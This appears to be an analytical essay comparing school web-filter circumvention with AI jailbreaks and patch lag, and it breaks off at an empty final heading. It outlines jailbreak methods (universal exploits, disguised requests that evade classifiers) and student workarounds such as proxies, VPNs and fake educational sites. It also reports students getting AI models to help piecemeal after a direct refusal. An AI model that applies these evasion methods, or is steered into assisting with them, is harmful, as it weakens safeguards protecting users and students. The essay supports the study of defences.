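# School internet filters and jailbreak patching: what one arms race suggests about the other

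## What school filters and AI safeguards try to block

A school internet filter is software that controls which web pages or services a student can reach. American schools began installing filters in the 1990s, and students have been finding and sharing workarounds, or methods of getting past a block, for about as long.

Companies that develop large AI models face a similar contest. A model such as ChatGPT or Claude can answer questions on nearly anything, including some things its developer does not want it to help with, so developers add safeguards. Users then look for jailbreaks, which are prompts or series of prompts that get the model to help anyway. In both fields, once someone has seen a workaround, the defender usually responds with a patch, a change to the filter or safeguard. But the two kinds of block work on rather different principles, and how far lessons from one apply to the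 other depends a lot on how each works.

### How a school filter decides

All four basic methods already existed in 2002, when the US National Research Council's *Youth, Pornography, and the Internet* described them.

The most common filtering method is the blocklist, a list of addresses or words that the filter's vendor keeps current. When a student requests a page, the filter checks the address against the list and blocks the page if it finds a match. An entry can cover a whole site, one directory or a single page. Vendors' lists at the time ran from several hundred thousand sites to 2 million, according to a later chapter of the same book, the National Academies' *Technology-Based Tools for Users*. A person or program judged each of those sites days, weeks or even months before the student's request, and the page may have changed since then. If a list uses numeric addresses, an entry for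 a pornographic site may also block a children's site on the same server, because several websites can share one number.

Keyword matching needs no prior knowledge of the site. The filter looks for forbidden words in the address, the search query or the page, typically using a list of several hundred. Because words can have more than one meaning, this can block harmless pages. A crude filter that blocks "breast" also blocks information about breast cancer, and one product blocked the online biographies of federal commissioners who had graduated magna cum laude because they contained the word "cum". Matching whole phrases reduces these errors somewhat.

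A list of approved sites lets students reach only what somebody has already checked and blocks everything else by default. Very little unsuitable material gets through, but students also lose access to most of the web, which is why the committee expected this kind of service to appeal mainly to families with fairly young children.

Real-time analysis examines content as it arrives, before the student sees it. In the better versions, a developer collects texts that people have sorted into acceptable and unacceptable, and the program finds statistical patterns in them, such as how often certain words occur or which words appear together. It then uses those patterns to sort new pages, so it can catch pages that nobody has listed. In 2002 this was hard to do well, and few vendors sold it. Image recognition was even less reliable, and sometimes misclassified pictures of apple pies and the California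 desert as naked people.

Commercial products mix these methods. Many now run as an extension in the student's browser, so that the school's blocks follow the student home.

### What the Children's Internet Protection Act requires

American schools filter the internet partly because federal money depends on it. The *Children's Internet Protection Act* (CIPA) became law in December 2000. Nearly three-quarters of schools already had a filter around that time. CIPA attaches conditions to E-Rate, a programme that gives schools and libraries discounts on communications services, but it does not order any school to filter. A school must certify that it meets the conditions if it wants the discount on internet access or on the connections inside its buildings, but not if it takes the discount only for telecommunications service.

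The current statute, published on GovInfo, requires the filter to protect against only three kinds of "visual depictions": obscene images, child pornography and, on computers that minors are using, images "harmful to minors". A minor is anyone under 17. Images are "harmful to minors" if they are sexual and lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for that age group. The filter must also protect against obscene images and child pornography when adults use the computers, but an authorized staff member may turn it off for an adult's research or other lawful purpose.

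Because the Act covers only pictures, federal law does not require schools to block games, chat or written material about drugs. The Act lets the school board or another local authority decide whether to block them, and it bars federal agencies from second-guessing that decision. After an auditor faulted a school for allowing Facebook and MySpace, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which writes the E-Rate rules, replied in the Federal Register (2011) that such sites are not in themselves harmful to minors.

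Besides blocking, the statute requires a school to certify that its internet safety policy includes "monitoring the online activities of minors". The parallel paragraph for libraries has no such requirement, and USAC's *CIPA*, the guidance from E-Rate's administrator, makes the same distinction. What counts as monitoring is less clear, because the statute's list of definitions omits it. A disclaimer elsewhere in the Act rules out any reading that would require "the tracking of Internet use by any identifiable minor or adult user", and the FCC's short public guide, *Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA)*, repeats the point. On a plain reading, a teacher walking between the desks might meet the requirement.

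Supervision, meaning watching, recording and following up on what identified users do whether or not anything is blocked, therefore goes further than Congress required. Many schools used software to do it anyway.

The school must also hold one public meeting on its policy and, since July 2012, provide for teaching pupils about online behaviour, including cyberbullying. A school that knowingly breaks its certification must repay the discounts. As passed, the Act also required filtering, but not monitoring, at schools that did not take the E-Rate discounts and used certain federal education grants to buy computers or internet access.

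### The layers of an AI safeguard

AI developers worry most about their models helping with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. They also try to stop more ordinary misuse, such as phishing emails. They generally use several layers of safeguards to block both.

The first layer is the model's own training. After a model has learned to produce text, its developer trains it further on people's ratings of its answers, which makes helpful and harmless answers more likely and dangerous ones less likely. The resulting tendency to refuse is slow to change because it is spread through the model, with no list of forbidden requests to edit. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) points out that retraining a leading model is expensive, and that the safety training of models in use is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks.

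The second layer consists of classifiers, separate models that check what goes into or comes out of the main model and can block it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI company Anthropic builds them. The team writes a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules that restricts some content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals, and permits other content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model then generates many examples of both kinds, and the team creates more by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. The team trains the classifiers on all these examples. One classifier checks the user's prompt. Another scores the answer roughly word by word as the main model writes it, and cuts it off if the score crosses a threshold.

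Checking the prompt and answer separately can miss harmful exchanges, because an answer can look innocent to anyone who has not read the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that catches some of these cases by reading the answer together with the prompt. Running it on every exchange takes a lot of computing power, so a lighter check screens them first. In one version, about a tenth of traffic went on to the second check. The first check can be oversensitive, since flagging an exchange only sends it on for closer inspection.

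AI safeguards can also move users to an older model instead of refusing to answer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that this happened to users of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions.

Classifiers sit outside the model, so a developer can add, loosen or replace them without retraining it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released with two levels of safeguards. The general release has extra safeguards that stop certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

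The third layer is action against accounts, such as suspending or banning a user. OpenAI's (2025) overview of its safety work includes automated systems, blocklists and public reports on its enforcement actions. This layer needs records because it deals with a person over time, while the other two deal with a single exchange. Zvi also mentioned that users of Fable 5 had to accept that Anthropic would keep their data for 30 days. Of the measures AI companies take, account enforcement is the closest to supervision in schools.

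Layered safeguards can be useful even if no layer is perfect. Sharma and colleagues use the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which each slice has holes but the holes seldom line up. The National Academies committee had made much the same case for combining filtering methods, since each fails for different reasons.

### Jailbreaks, single-use and universal

Suppose a publisher has trained its chatbot never to give away the ending of a detective novel. The chatbot refuses when asked outright who did it. One reader then asks it to write a farewell letter from the murderer in a particular book, and the chatbot signs the letter with the murderer's name. That is a jailbreak, but it took some thought and works for only one book. Another reader writes a long scene about an archivist who must read last chapters aloud for the record, and leaves a blank for the title. If the scene works with almost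 any title, it is a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for many different forbidden requests, so people can reuse and share it.

Piet and colleagues call the reusable part of a jailbreak the exploit and the request inserted into it the payload. They believe most jailbreaks in circulation are universal, because a single-use one takes effort to create and is no use to anyone else.

Piet and colleagues use "universal" for a jailbreak that works with any payload. Sharma and colleagues require less breadth but better answers. Their universal jailbreak must reliably draw out detailed, specific answers to the vast majority of questions in one domain, so it can work for chemistry and be useless for everything else. They concentrate on this kind because a novice trying to make a weapon would need a long run of correct answers and could not tell a wrong one from a right one. A jailbreak that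 gets only one answer out of ten would not be much use to a novice.

### Where a request goes and what it says

An address blocklist checks where a request is going, while a classifier checks the content of the request or the answer. How people get around each one depends on what it checks.

The standard way around a blocklist is a web proxy, an intermediary site that fetches the blocked page for the user. The filter can check only the proxy's address, and the student gets the whole page unchanged. To get past a classifier, an attacker has to disguise the wording of a request so that the classifier passes it but the main model can still understand it. Such disguises can make the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues ran a set of hard science questions through two of them, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. They are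 only partly reassured by this, because the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Patches also differ in how many workarounds they stop. Adding an address to a blocklist usually stops only that address, while retraining a classifier on a new jailbreak may also stop some or all related jailbreaks. Patch reach is the number of related workarounds a patch stops besides the one that prompted it. Patch lag is the time from a workaround's first use until the patch takes effect for users.

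Some school filters sort pages by statistics learned from examples, an early form of the AI classifier, so the two principles do not divide neatly between schools and AI companies. Even so, most blocking in schools relied on lists.

### Counting the errors

Any of these systems can make two kinds of error. Overblocking is blocking legitimate material or requests, and underblocking is letting through what the system should have stopped. Attack success rate, a narrower measure, is the share of attempts with a given jailbreak that obtain the forbidden help. The numbers below are invented and describe an AI service that handles 10,000 requests in a day.

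| Type of request | Total | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 9,900 | 99 | 9,801 |
| Forbidden, asked plainly | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| Forbidden, asked with jailbreak J | 40 | 10 | 30 |

The overblocking rate is 99 out of 9,900 legitimate requests, or 1%. The underblocking rate is 33 out of 100 forbidden requests, or 33%. If every request let through got a full answer, the attack success rate of jailbreak J is 30 out of 40, or 75%, well above the overall underblocking rate. Although the service blocks only 1% of legitimate requests, they account for 99 of its 166 blocks, or about 60%. The National Academies committee noted the same effect on the web, where most pages are innocuous and even a low error rate blocks a great many of them.

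The committee also held that reducing one kind of error always increases the other. That is true for a given method, where the only option is to move the threshold. At the extreme, according to another National Academies text, unplugging the cable gives 100 percent protection. A better method can reduce both kinds of error, but it still needs a threshold. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it acknowledged that it had set its threshold cautiously and that benign requests would sometimes trigger the classifiers.

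Some complaints about overblocking are about the school's policy rather than the filter. If a school chooses to block information about drugs, and a pupil writing an essay on marijuana finds a page blocked, the filter has done what the school wanted. The National Academies committee used "overblocking" only for cases where the person who set the policy would look at the blocked page and agree that it should have been allowed.

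Attack success rates need similar care because they depend on what counts as success. In an automated test by Sharma and colleagues, a model refused 14% of jailbreak attempts from a set held back from training, and over 95% when guarded by classifiers. The attack success rate was therefore at most 86% without the classifiers and under 5% with them. It may have been lower, since a model can fail to refuse and still give a useless answer. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues graded the content of answers in their tests with human attackers. They counted an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many points on a marking scheme as an unguarded model's answer did.

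## How students got round school filters, from the 1990s to 2026

Early school filters mostly checked a page's address against a list, so early workarounds got the same page from a different address. Much of what followed over the next thirty years repeated this pattern, with vendors finding something else for the filter to check and someone then finding a way to change that too. Often, the workaround was software that an adult had written for another purpose and students then adopted.

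EdTech Magazine's *The Internet Filtering Battlefield* (2008), written from inside the IT department of Modesto City Schools in California, describes the first decade of moves in order. It gives only one district's view, from the defender's side, but is fairly frank about which workarounds were hard to stop.

### Copies and public proxies

Search engines kept copies of the pages they indexed, and the Internet Archive kept old versions of whole sites. The copies were older than the live pages, but they sat at the search engine's or the Archive's own address, which schools had good reasons to allow. A filter that blocked Playboy's site could still let a student read its online editions in the Archive, back to 1996. By 2008 most commercial filters blocked this route. If a school's filter did not, EdTech Magazine advised getting an update or shopping for another product.

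Other early tricks worked because simple filters matched only the exact entries on their lists. Turner (2021), in *An investigation into the efficacy of URL content filtering systems*, a master's thesis about one Australian high school, mentions replacing a site's name with its numeric address, or using the address of its mobile version. The simplest filters missed both if their lists held only the site's usual name. Filters that looked up which site a numeric address belonged to could still block the first trick.

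Public web proxies were a bigger problem for vendors, because one proxy could fetch any blocked page. Vendors added proxies to their blocklists, usually within days, since their staff could find public proxies just as students could. People then opened new proxies and announced them on websites and mailing lists.

The blocklist at Turner's school had grown to 1,393 entries. The part he reprints, roughly from D to H, includes dozens of proxies with names such as "dontfilter" and "eatmybrowser", among game sites and advertising networks. One entry blocked every address ending in .info, and Turner could not find out why. In each of the two periods he studied, students made no requests for at least 70% of the entries. He attributes this to staff adding to the list over the years without maintaining it. Proxy entries probably become obsolete faster than most, because a proxy is much less useful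 once filters block it.

### A proxy at home

In 2003 Bennett Haselton released Circumventor, a free program that made it much easier to run a private proxy. Haselton had founded Peacefire, a group that opposed internet censorship even for schoolchildren. The International Broadcasting Bureau, the US government agency that oversaw the Voice of America's radio and web services, funded the program. *Anti-Censorship Tool Would Evade Porn Filters* (Trotter, 2003) reported that the agency wanted to help people in countries such as China and Cuba read news that their governments blocked. Less than a year earlier, federal law had begun requiring American school districts to filter the internet.

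Someone with an unfiltered connection ran a program called Circumventor on an ordinary Windows computer, usually at home. A student at school could then enter that computer's address in a browser and fetch blocked pages through it. Setting up such a proxy had previously taken an expert, but with Circumventor someone with modest skills could do it in a few minutes.

A Circumventor computer worked on the same principle as a public proxy, but only a handful of people might know its address, so a filter vendor had little chance of coming across it. David Burt, a spokesman for the filtering company N2H2, said the company's widely used school filter would detect a Circumventor computer if a substantial number of people used it. He conceded that someone who shared it with ten friends could probably get past the filter. Haselton thought that filter companies could defeat the program, but that doing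 so would take a few months and require schools to install upgrades.

The agency's programme manager said he did not want to spend taxpayers' money on helping people browse pornography, but this hardly mattered once the software was free on the web. When Trotter wrote, nobody had reported Circumventor being used in a school. By 2008, EdTech Magazine described home proxies as among the harder things for a district to find. To find them, Modesto relied on teachers noticing odd addresses in browser histories and on students bragging.

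### Traffic patterns, encryption and certificates

Vendors responded to home proxies by no longer relying on the address to identify them. A browser and a proxy exchange messages in a recognisable sequence, and several large filtering companies began checking traffic for that sequence, a method called proxy pattern matching. It could catch a proxy that nobody had listed, including one that a student had set up the night before, so it had much better patch reach than adding another address to the blocklist.

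Proxy operators then encrypted the connection. The filter could still detect that a school computer was connected to an outside machine, but it could no longer examine the messages for a pattern. EdTech Magazine explained that a filtering server of the time had far too little processing power to decrypt the traffic as it passed. Schools also could not block all encrypted traffic, because they used encrypted sites for their own daily business.

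So vendors looked for something they could check without reading the messages. An encrypted site presents a certificate, a digital document used to verify its identity, and filters began blocking encrypted proxy sites that lacked a valid one. According to the Modesto account, this seemed to favour the schools for the time being. But some legitimate organisations had set up their certificates badly, and when Modesto turned its filter to the highest setting, it almost immediately blocked several government agencies the district did business with.

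Decryption later became practical. Turner describes network equipment that can intercept an encrypted connection and inspect what passes through, but it costs more, is harder to configure and slows traffic down. By 2025, Linewize's *How Your Students are Getting Around the Web Filter* treated this inspection as an ordinary option that a school had to remember to turn on.

AI companies are better placed than schools to see what users send. A school filter sits between two computers that can encrypt their traffic so that the filter cannot read it, whereas an AI company runs the model that has to read the request. An attacker can therefore disguise a request but cannot hide it from the company entirely.

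### VPNs and school laptops

A virtual private network, or VPN, works like an encrypted proxy but covers all of a device's traffic, not just web pages. An app on the device sends the traffic through an encrypted connection to an outside server, which passes it on. A filter on the school's network can examine only the connection to that server. VPNs have many ordinary uses, such as letting employees reach an office network from home, and companies offer them as simple phone apps.

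Schools responded by blocking known VPN services. *The case for on-campus open internet* (Crain, 2019), an opinion piece by a student at Palisades Charter High School in Los Angeles, reports that the school had blocked VPNs as a category, but the services kept building new networks. The school's IT director, Jeff Roepel, compared this to an arms race. The school had paid over $20,000 for its filtering equipment and about $25,000 more for a three-year licence that kept its definitions of bad sites up to date. Crain thought students could still get round the filter in seconds.

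Students with their own phones did not always need a VPN, because a filter on the school's network has no effect on a phone using the mobile network. In 2008, THE Journal's *What Are We Protecting Them From?* noted that students were already visiting social networks on iPhones in the school cafeteria, some of them over the local mobile network.

School-owned laptops gave districts more control, since the school could install filtering software on the machine itself and stop students from installing other programs, such as VPN apps. Students then looked for ways round the restrictions on the laptop. In 2005, thirteen high school students in Kutztown, Pennsylvania, got past the password on their school laptops, which the school had taped to the back of each machine. They viewed pornography, installed messaging and file-sharing programs, and spied on their teachers' screens.

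More recent gaps are similar. Linewize describes students using browser settings that let them add unapproved extensions or sign in with a personal account. Some apps also contain their own small browser, which can open sites that the main browser blocks. Schools can close most of these gaps by changing their settings and checking devices regularly, but a better filter would not help much.

The filtering company DNSFilter (2025) argued that school phone bans made students more likely to use school devices for what they had been doing on their phones. This is plausible, but DNSFilter sells protection against the resulting risks.

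### Proxies at trusted addresses

The most recent workarounds return to the principle of the cached page by putting material at an address the school needs to keep open. Cloud storage services, website builders and platforms for learning to code all let users publish their own pages, so a student can host a proxy on one of them, often with ready-made software. The proxy's address then belongs to a company whose services teachers use every day, and blocking the whole service would also disrupt many lessons.

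*How Students Bypass School Web Filters in 2026*, by Lightspeed Systems, another filtering company, describes how students can also get a new address trusted. A student uses AI to produce a convincing educational site, waits for the filter's vendor to classify it as education, and then replaces the content with a proxy or a page of games. This exploits the delay between classifying a site and serving it to a student, a weakness of blocklists from the beginning.

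Lightspeed and Linewize both recommend analysing the page while the student has it open. Lightspeed's browser extension examines the page's code, its layout and the connections it makes. Proxies built from the same software tend to share recognisable code, even when students rename or repackage them. The extension also rescans the page from time to time, in case someone has swapped the content. Linewize describes the change as a shift from identifying a site to checking what it is doing.

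Real-time analysis was an older idea, but the newer versions make school filters more like the classifiers that AI companies use, because they judge the content itself at the moment of use. Like those classifiers, they also raise false alarms. Lightspeed advises schools to run its detector for at least two weeks without blocking anything, since "a significant share" of what it flags at first is legitimate traffic that resembles a proxy.

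It is hard to tell how well this works. Lightspeed says detection has "caught up", but its page gives no error rates, and the product was still in early access. The company does make a reasonable case that some workarounds have become dangerous to students. On one group of bypass sites, the first click anywhere opened a page with malware disguised as a VPN download.

Students now also use AI to help them get round school filters. According to Linewize, most models refuse a direct request for a way past the filter, but may explain the general ideas while refusing. The student can then ask narrower, permissible questions about proxies, or have the model fix code. This is close to a jailbreak, although each question may be innocent by itself.

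### How many students got past the filter

In 2008 the online safety specialist Nancy Willard told THE Journal that she had asked a small focus group of students in one school district whether they knew how to get round its filter, and all of them did. A handful of students in one district is weak evidence, and knowing a workaround doesn't mean they used it.

Turner had far better data because he could examine the filter's own logs, which covered August to December of 2010 and 2011 at a high school in Western Australia. After removing staff and automatic accounts, he had about 42 million student requests from 2010 and 31 million from 2011. He searched these for every site on the school's blocklist and checked whether the filter had allowed or denied each request.

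By his count, 95% of the 1,672 students in the 2010 logs and 86% of the 1,771 in the 2011 logs got past the filter, all in the same way. The school's filter passed requests on to a second proxy server further up the network, and if a computer addressed its requests directly to that server, the filter let them through without applying the blocklist. The filter denied every request for a blocked site that came in the normal way, so it would have scored perfectly in a laboratory test.

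These percentages are much weaker evidence about what students chose to do. In 2010 about 96% of all student requests went through the second server, including requests for acceptable sites. Turner suspects that someone had preset many of the school's computers to use it, so that most students were bypassing the filter without knowing. The blocklist also included advertising and visitor-counting services that load automatically inside other pages, and a news site that was Internet Explorer's default home page. On a preset computer, opening the browser might have been enough to put a student among the 95%.

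The logs contain some signs of deliberate attempts. In 2010 they recorded over 314,000 requests for one public proxy advertised as a way round school restrictions. A single visit can generate many requests, so this figure does not show how many students tried it.

The school's staff do not seem to have noticed any of this. Adding the second server to the blocklist would have closed the gap. In the months between the two sets of logs, a new employee experimenting with the settings had disabled both the filter and its logging, and nobody discovered the problem until Turner visited. Turner cautions that one school cannot represent all schools, but his study shows how one wrong setting can leave a filter blocking very little of what is on its list.

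The filtering company Bloxx instead surveyed IT staff, about 250 of them in the United States and Britain. The survey, published in 2014, was its third in five years. According to THE Journal's *Schools Still Swatting Anonymous Proxy Usage*, two in five were spending more time dealing with proxies than a year earlier. About two-thirds said they identified and blocked new proxies within a few hours, while a third took from a few days to more than a week. Tech & Learning's *Study*, which appears to cover the same survey, gives 66% for "a few hours" and 27% for a day or more.

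These figures come from Bloxx, which was selling a product that it said could identify proxies in real time. Tech & Learning also reports that 67% of schools and colleges were "still struggling" with proxies, while THE Journal quotes Bloxx's chief executive as surprised that almost 33% considered them "not a problem". Since the two figures add up to 100%, "struggling" may just mean everyone who did not choose "not a problem". A more basic flaw is that staff can only report detection times for proxies they have found. Turner's school could have answered "a few hours" in good faith while nearly all its traffic bypassed the filter.

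The best independent figures come from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group. In its report *Out of Step* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2025), 62% of high school students said they had used workarounds to avoid their school's filter, and 75% of teachers said students had done so. These questions went to 1,248 students and 977 teachers who said their school used a filter. According to the report's supporting slides, the surveys ran online from June to August 2024, and the data were weighted to match the student population by race and LGBTQ+ status.

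The 75% is a share of teachers, so it does not mean that three-quarters of students used workarounds. The 62% is a share of students, but it includes both those who tried a proxy once and those who use a VPN every day. Some students may also have exaggerated or kept quiet. Laird told The Markup that she found the teachers' figure striking (*Online Censorship In Schools Is ‘More Pervasive' Than Expected, New Data Shows*, 2025).

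Two other figures suggest less circumvention. Lightspeed says roughly one in three students has tried to bypass a filter, but gives no source. At Palisades, Roepel told Crain that less than 1% of traffic concerned blocked categories and that students rarely tried to reach a blocked site during school hours. His figure would miss much of what students did over a VPN, since the filter could not identify the sites they visited.

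Most American high school students have probably got round a filter at some point, though it is quite possible that most of those who have do it rarely. None of the surveys gives a figure comparable to the attack success rates that AI companies measure, because the surveys count people rather than attempts.

### From pornography to chatbots

The sites that students wanted to reach also changed. EdTech Magazine reported that until about 2003 most students who tried to bypass filters wanted pornography or other inappropriate content. By 2008 the reason they gave most often was social networking, and one fifth-grader in Modesto had tried to get to MySpace, which had a minimum age of 14. Students caught using a proxy had an obvious motive to mention MySpace rather than pornography, but the change fits with how popular social networks had become. In a 2007 study by the National School Boards Association,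 cited by THE Journal, 96% of the 1,277 responding students with internet access had used some kind of social networking.

The Deleting Online Predators Act, introduced in Congress in 2006, would have required schools that took E-Rate money to also block social networks, but it never became law. Many schools blocked the sites anyway. In the 2024 survey, 73% of teachers said their school blocked social media. Games have remained popular, and Lightspeed says a growing share of bypass activity in 2026 comes from students who open pages of game tiles and have no interest in the wider internet.

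School districts began restricting AI chatbots within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Los Angeles Unified, the second-largest district in the country, banned ChatGPT that December. New York City, the largest, blocked it on school devices and networks in January 2023, and districts including Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland followed. But Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* that by May 2023 New York's schools chancellor was ready to "embrace" ChatGPT, and by August Los Angeles was also considering a more permissive policy.

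Both districts reversed their policies again on September 2, 2026. New York banned AI learning tools for its elementary and middle school students, who number roughly 600,000 according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). Hours later, Los Angeles announced a moratorium on generative AI for the school year, covering all of its estimated 378,000 students. K-12 Dive reported that Los Angeles students aged 13 or over could previously use approved AI tools after taking a digital citizenship course and reviewing the district's policy.

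Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* for Education Week, describes several exceptions to the New York policy. Students in special education and those learning English may use AI if they need it to follow the curriculum. High school students may use a small number of vetted tools in five pilot programmes, in no more than five classes per school. Chatbots that offer companionship or emotional support are banned for everyone. The city also planned to turn off the AI features in about 38 other educational products on school devices, and to drop any product whose AI features could not be turned off.

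That last measure shows how much harder blocking had become since 2023. ChatGPT was then a single service with its own address, which a district could add to a blocklist. By 2026 generative AI was part of search engines, presentation software, translation tools and text-to-speech programs. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, said in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) that turning it off for entire schools was very difficult and perhaps impossible. He took the bans to mean mainly that districts would turn off chatbots and tools that write essays or solve maths problems for students.

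Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who leads a group calling for caution about AI in schools, said that giving up on a ban because AI is in everything is "a lazy argument". She thinks restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features from their products. New York's approach gives them some reason to do so, since a company that cannot switch off its AI features risks losing the country's largest school district as a customer.

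Restrictions on school devices don't cover a student's own phone or home computer. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education nonprofit Digital Promise, objected that children from better-off families would learn to use AI anyway, while poorer children would go without. Districts also couldn't control some of the AI on school devices. Google's search engine now shows an AI-written summary with its results by default, so Los Angeles told students not to interact with it.

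## How quickly a new block arrives, and why that matters

Most school filters eventually blocked any public proxy that became popular, but by then students may have moved on to another one. How well a filter worked against proxies therefore depended a lot on timing. Patch lag has three parts, and a defender can be very fast at two of them and still be slow overall. Detection lasts from the workaround's first use until the defender learns of it. Preparation lasts until someone has made a patch, which could mean adding an address to a list or training a new classifier. Distribution lasts until the patch is running on the systems people use.

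### Peacefire's mailing list

Peacefire, the group behind Circumventor, also ran public proxies and emailed their addresses to anyone who signed up. According to Peacefire's *bypass web filters (websense, 8e6, smartfilter, lightspeed, etc.)*, the group's home page from around 2012, a new address went out every three or four days. Employees of the filtering companies had also signed up, and they added each address to their databases as soon as it arrived. But filters in most places didn't receive the updated blocklist for another three or four days, and by then Peacefire had usually sent out the next address.

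School blocklists took about as long to update as new proxies took to arrive, so small differences in timing mattered. If a school's list took three days to update and new proxies came every four, students had no working address one day in four. With those numbers reversed, they always had at least one. These are Peacefire's own figures, and it had some reason to make its service sound reliable. But it also openly said that the filter vendors read its emails, which would not have helped promote the service.

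Some filters lagged much further behind. Haselton (2005), in *bypass blocking software with StupidCensorship.com*, told Peacefire's members that the major vendors would probably list his newest proxy, but that a high proportion of filtered computers rarely received new lists, either because their limited update subscriptions had run out or because administrators rarely installed updates. Haselton gave no numbers, but the patch lag on such a computer has no upper limit, and any proxy newer than the last update keeps working.

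Even a current list did not always help. Peacefire advised people to start with a proxy that had been widely known for months, because many networks had set up their filters in a way that left "https" addresses unblocked. Faster listing by the vendor would have made little difference to schools like these, which needed to fetch the list more often and check that the filter was applying it.

### A simple model of patch lag

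The simple model below is only meant to illustrate how patch lag combines with the supply of new workarounds. Its starting numbers come from Peacefire's schedule.

Suppose a new workaround appears every T days, and each one works for L days before a patch stops it. If L is shorter than T, there is a gap before the next one appears. The share of the time during which a workaround is open is

min(1, L/T)

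If a new workaround appears every 3.5 days and the defender takes 3.5 days to block each one, a workaround is always open. If the defender cuts that delay to one day, a workaround is open 29% of the time.

That works for a single group with a regular schedule. When many unconnected people produce workarounds, it is more realistic to assume that they appear at random, at an average rate of r per day. A workaround is open at a given moment if somebody released it within the last L days. On average there are rL such releases, and if they are independent of each other, the chance of there being none is e^(−rL). The chance that at least one is open is therefore

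1 − e^(−rL)

| New workarounds, on average | Patch lag | Chance that at least one is open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 every 3.5 days | 3.5 days | 63% |
| 1 every 3.5 days | 1 day | 25% |
| 10 every 3.5 days | 1 day | 94% |
| 10 every 3.5 days | 2.4 hours | 25% |

The first result is 63% rather than 100% because random releases bunch together and leave gaps. Patching in one day instead of 3.5 lowers the chance to 25%. But with ten such sources instead of one, the chance rises to 94%, and the defender has to patch in 2.4 hours to bring it back to 25%. The chance depends only on the product of r and L, so ten times as many workarounds cancel out patching ten times as fast.

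A defender can also lower r. If each patch stops some workarounds that nobody has released yet (its patch reach), those no longer count as new arrivals. If patches stop nine in ten future workarounds, ten sources do no more damage than one did before, and the chance falls from 94% to 25% without faster patching. Adding one Peacefire address to a blocklist didn't block the next address, so it didn't lower r.

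If some patches take longer than others, L in the second formula is the average lag, which a few very slow patches can raise a lot. Suppose a defender takes one day to patch each of nine workarounds and 100 days to patch the tenth. The average lag is 10.9 days. With one new workaround every 3.5 days, the chance that at least one is open is then about 96%.

The model uses a fixed r, which probably overstates the defender's success. Haselton pointed out that new proxies were cheap and easy to set up, so his subscribers could stay ahead even if the vendors got faster. If the lag had fallen to one day, Peacefire could have sent out a new address every day.

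### Patching a model on the company's own servers

When people use ChatGPT or Claude, the model and its classifiers run on the company's servers. When the company replaces a classifier, every user's next request goes through the new one. The update doesn't depend on a school administrator installing it or keeping a subscription current. This removes most of the distribution delay that kept Peacefire's proxies working.

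The safety training inside the model is much slower to change than a classifier, as Piet and colleagues pointed out. If a company publishes a model for people to run on their own computers, it cannot patch copies they have already downloaded. Some jailbreaks also work on several companies' models, so each company has to make its own patch. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two of these, one called "Inception". The center, at Carnegie Mellon University, has taken reports of software flaws and coordinated repairs between companies since 1988.

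Preparing a new block can be quick too, at least in the laboratory. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers get better at patching instead of looking for a perfect defence. A language model takes one observed jailbreak and writes up to a thousand similar ones aimed at other forbidden requests. The developer then trains a classifier on these together with harmless prompts. After seeing one example of each attack strategy, their best version cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by an average of 99.6%. However, they measured how many examples the defence needed, not how long a real company would take to respond. As they acknowledge, a company also needs procedures for testing and releasing a patch quickly.

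Detection is harder to speed up. Peng and colleagues assume that the company can recognise a jailbroken answer after sending it, using checks that would be too slow or expensive to run during the conversation. An AI company receives every request, but it has to find the few bad exchanges among an enormous number of ordinary ones, and a jailbreak that got past the classifier may well get past the later checks too. So companies also rely on outsiders to report jailbreaks.

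### Getting a report to someone who can act on it

Rich Barton-Cooper, of the research programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, think jailbreak reporting works badly. Their 2026 paper, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, says OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both run bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting jailbreaks that involve chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Those who turn down these terms have no safe way to send such a jailbreak directly to the developer.

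Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, and can send the same jailbreak to other affected companies, but Anthropic does not pay for reports.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, where they can mark an answer as unsafe but cannot describe the method that produced it. Google says that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. The results of Peng and colleagues support them, although Google could fairly answer that six known attack strategies are easier to block than new ones.

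In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The company technically receives such a report on the first day, but detection isn't complete until someone who can act on the report has read it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies may stay silent partly because they fear lawsuits, since a record of known risks could help a plaintiff prove negligence. They offer no direct evidence that this happened at xAI.

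### Documented response times

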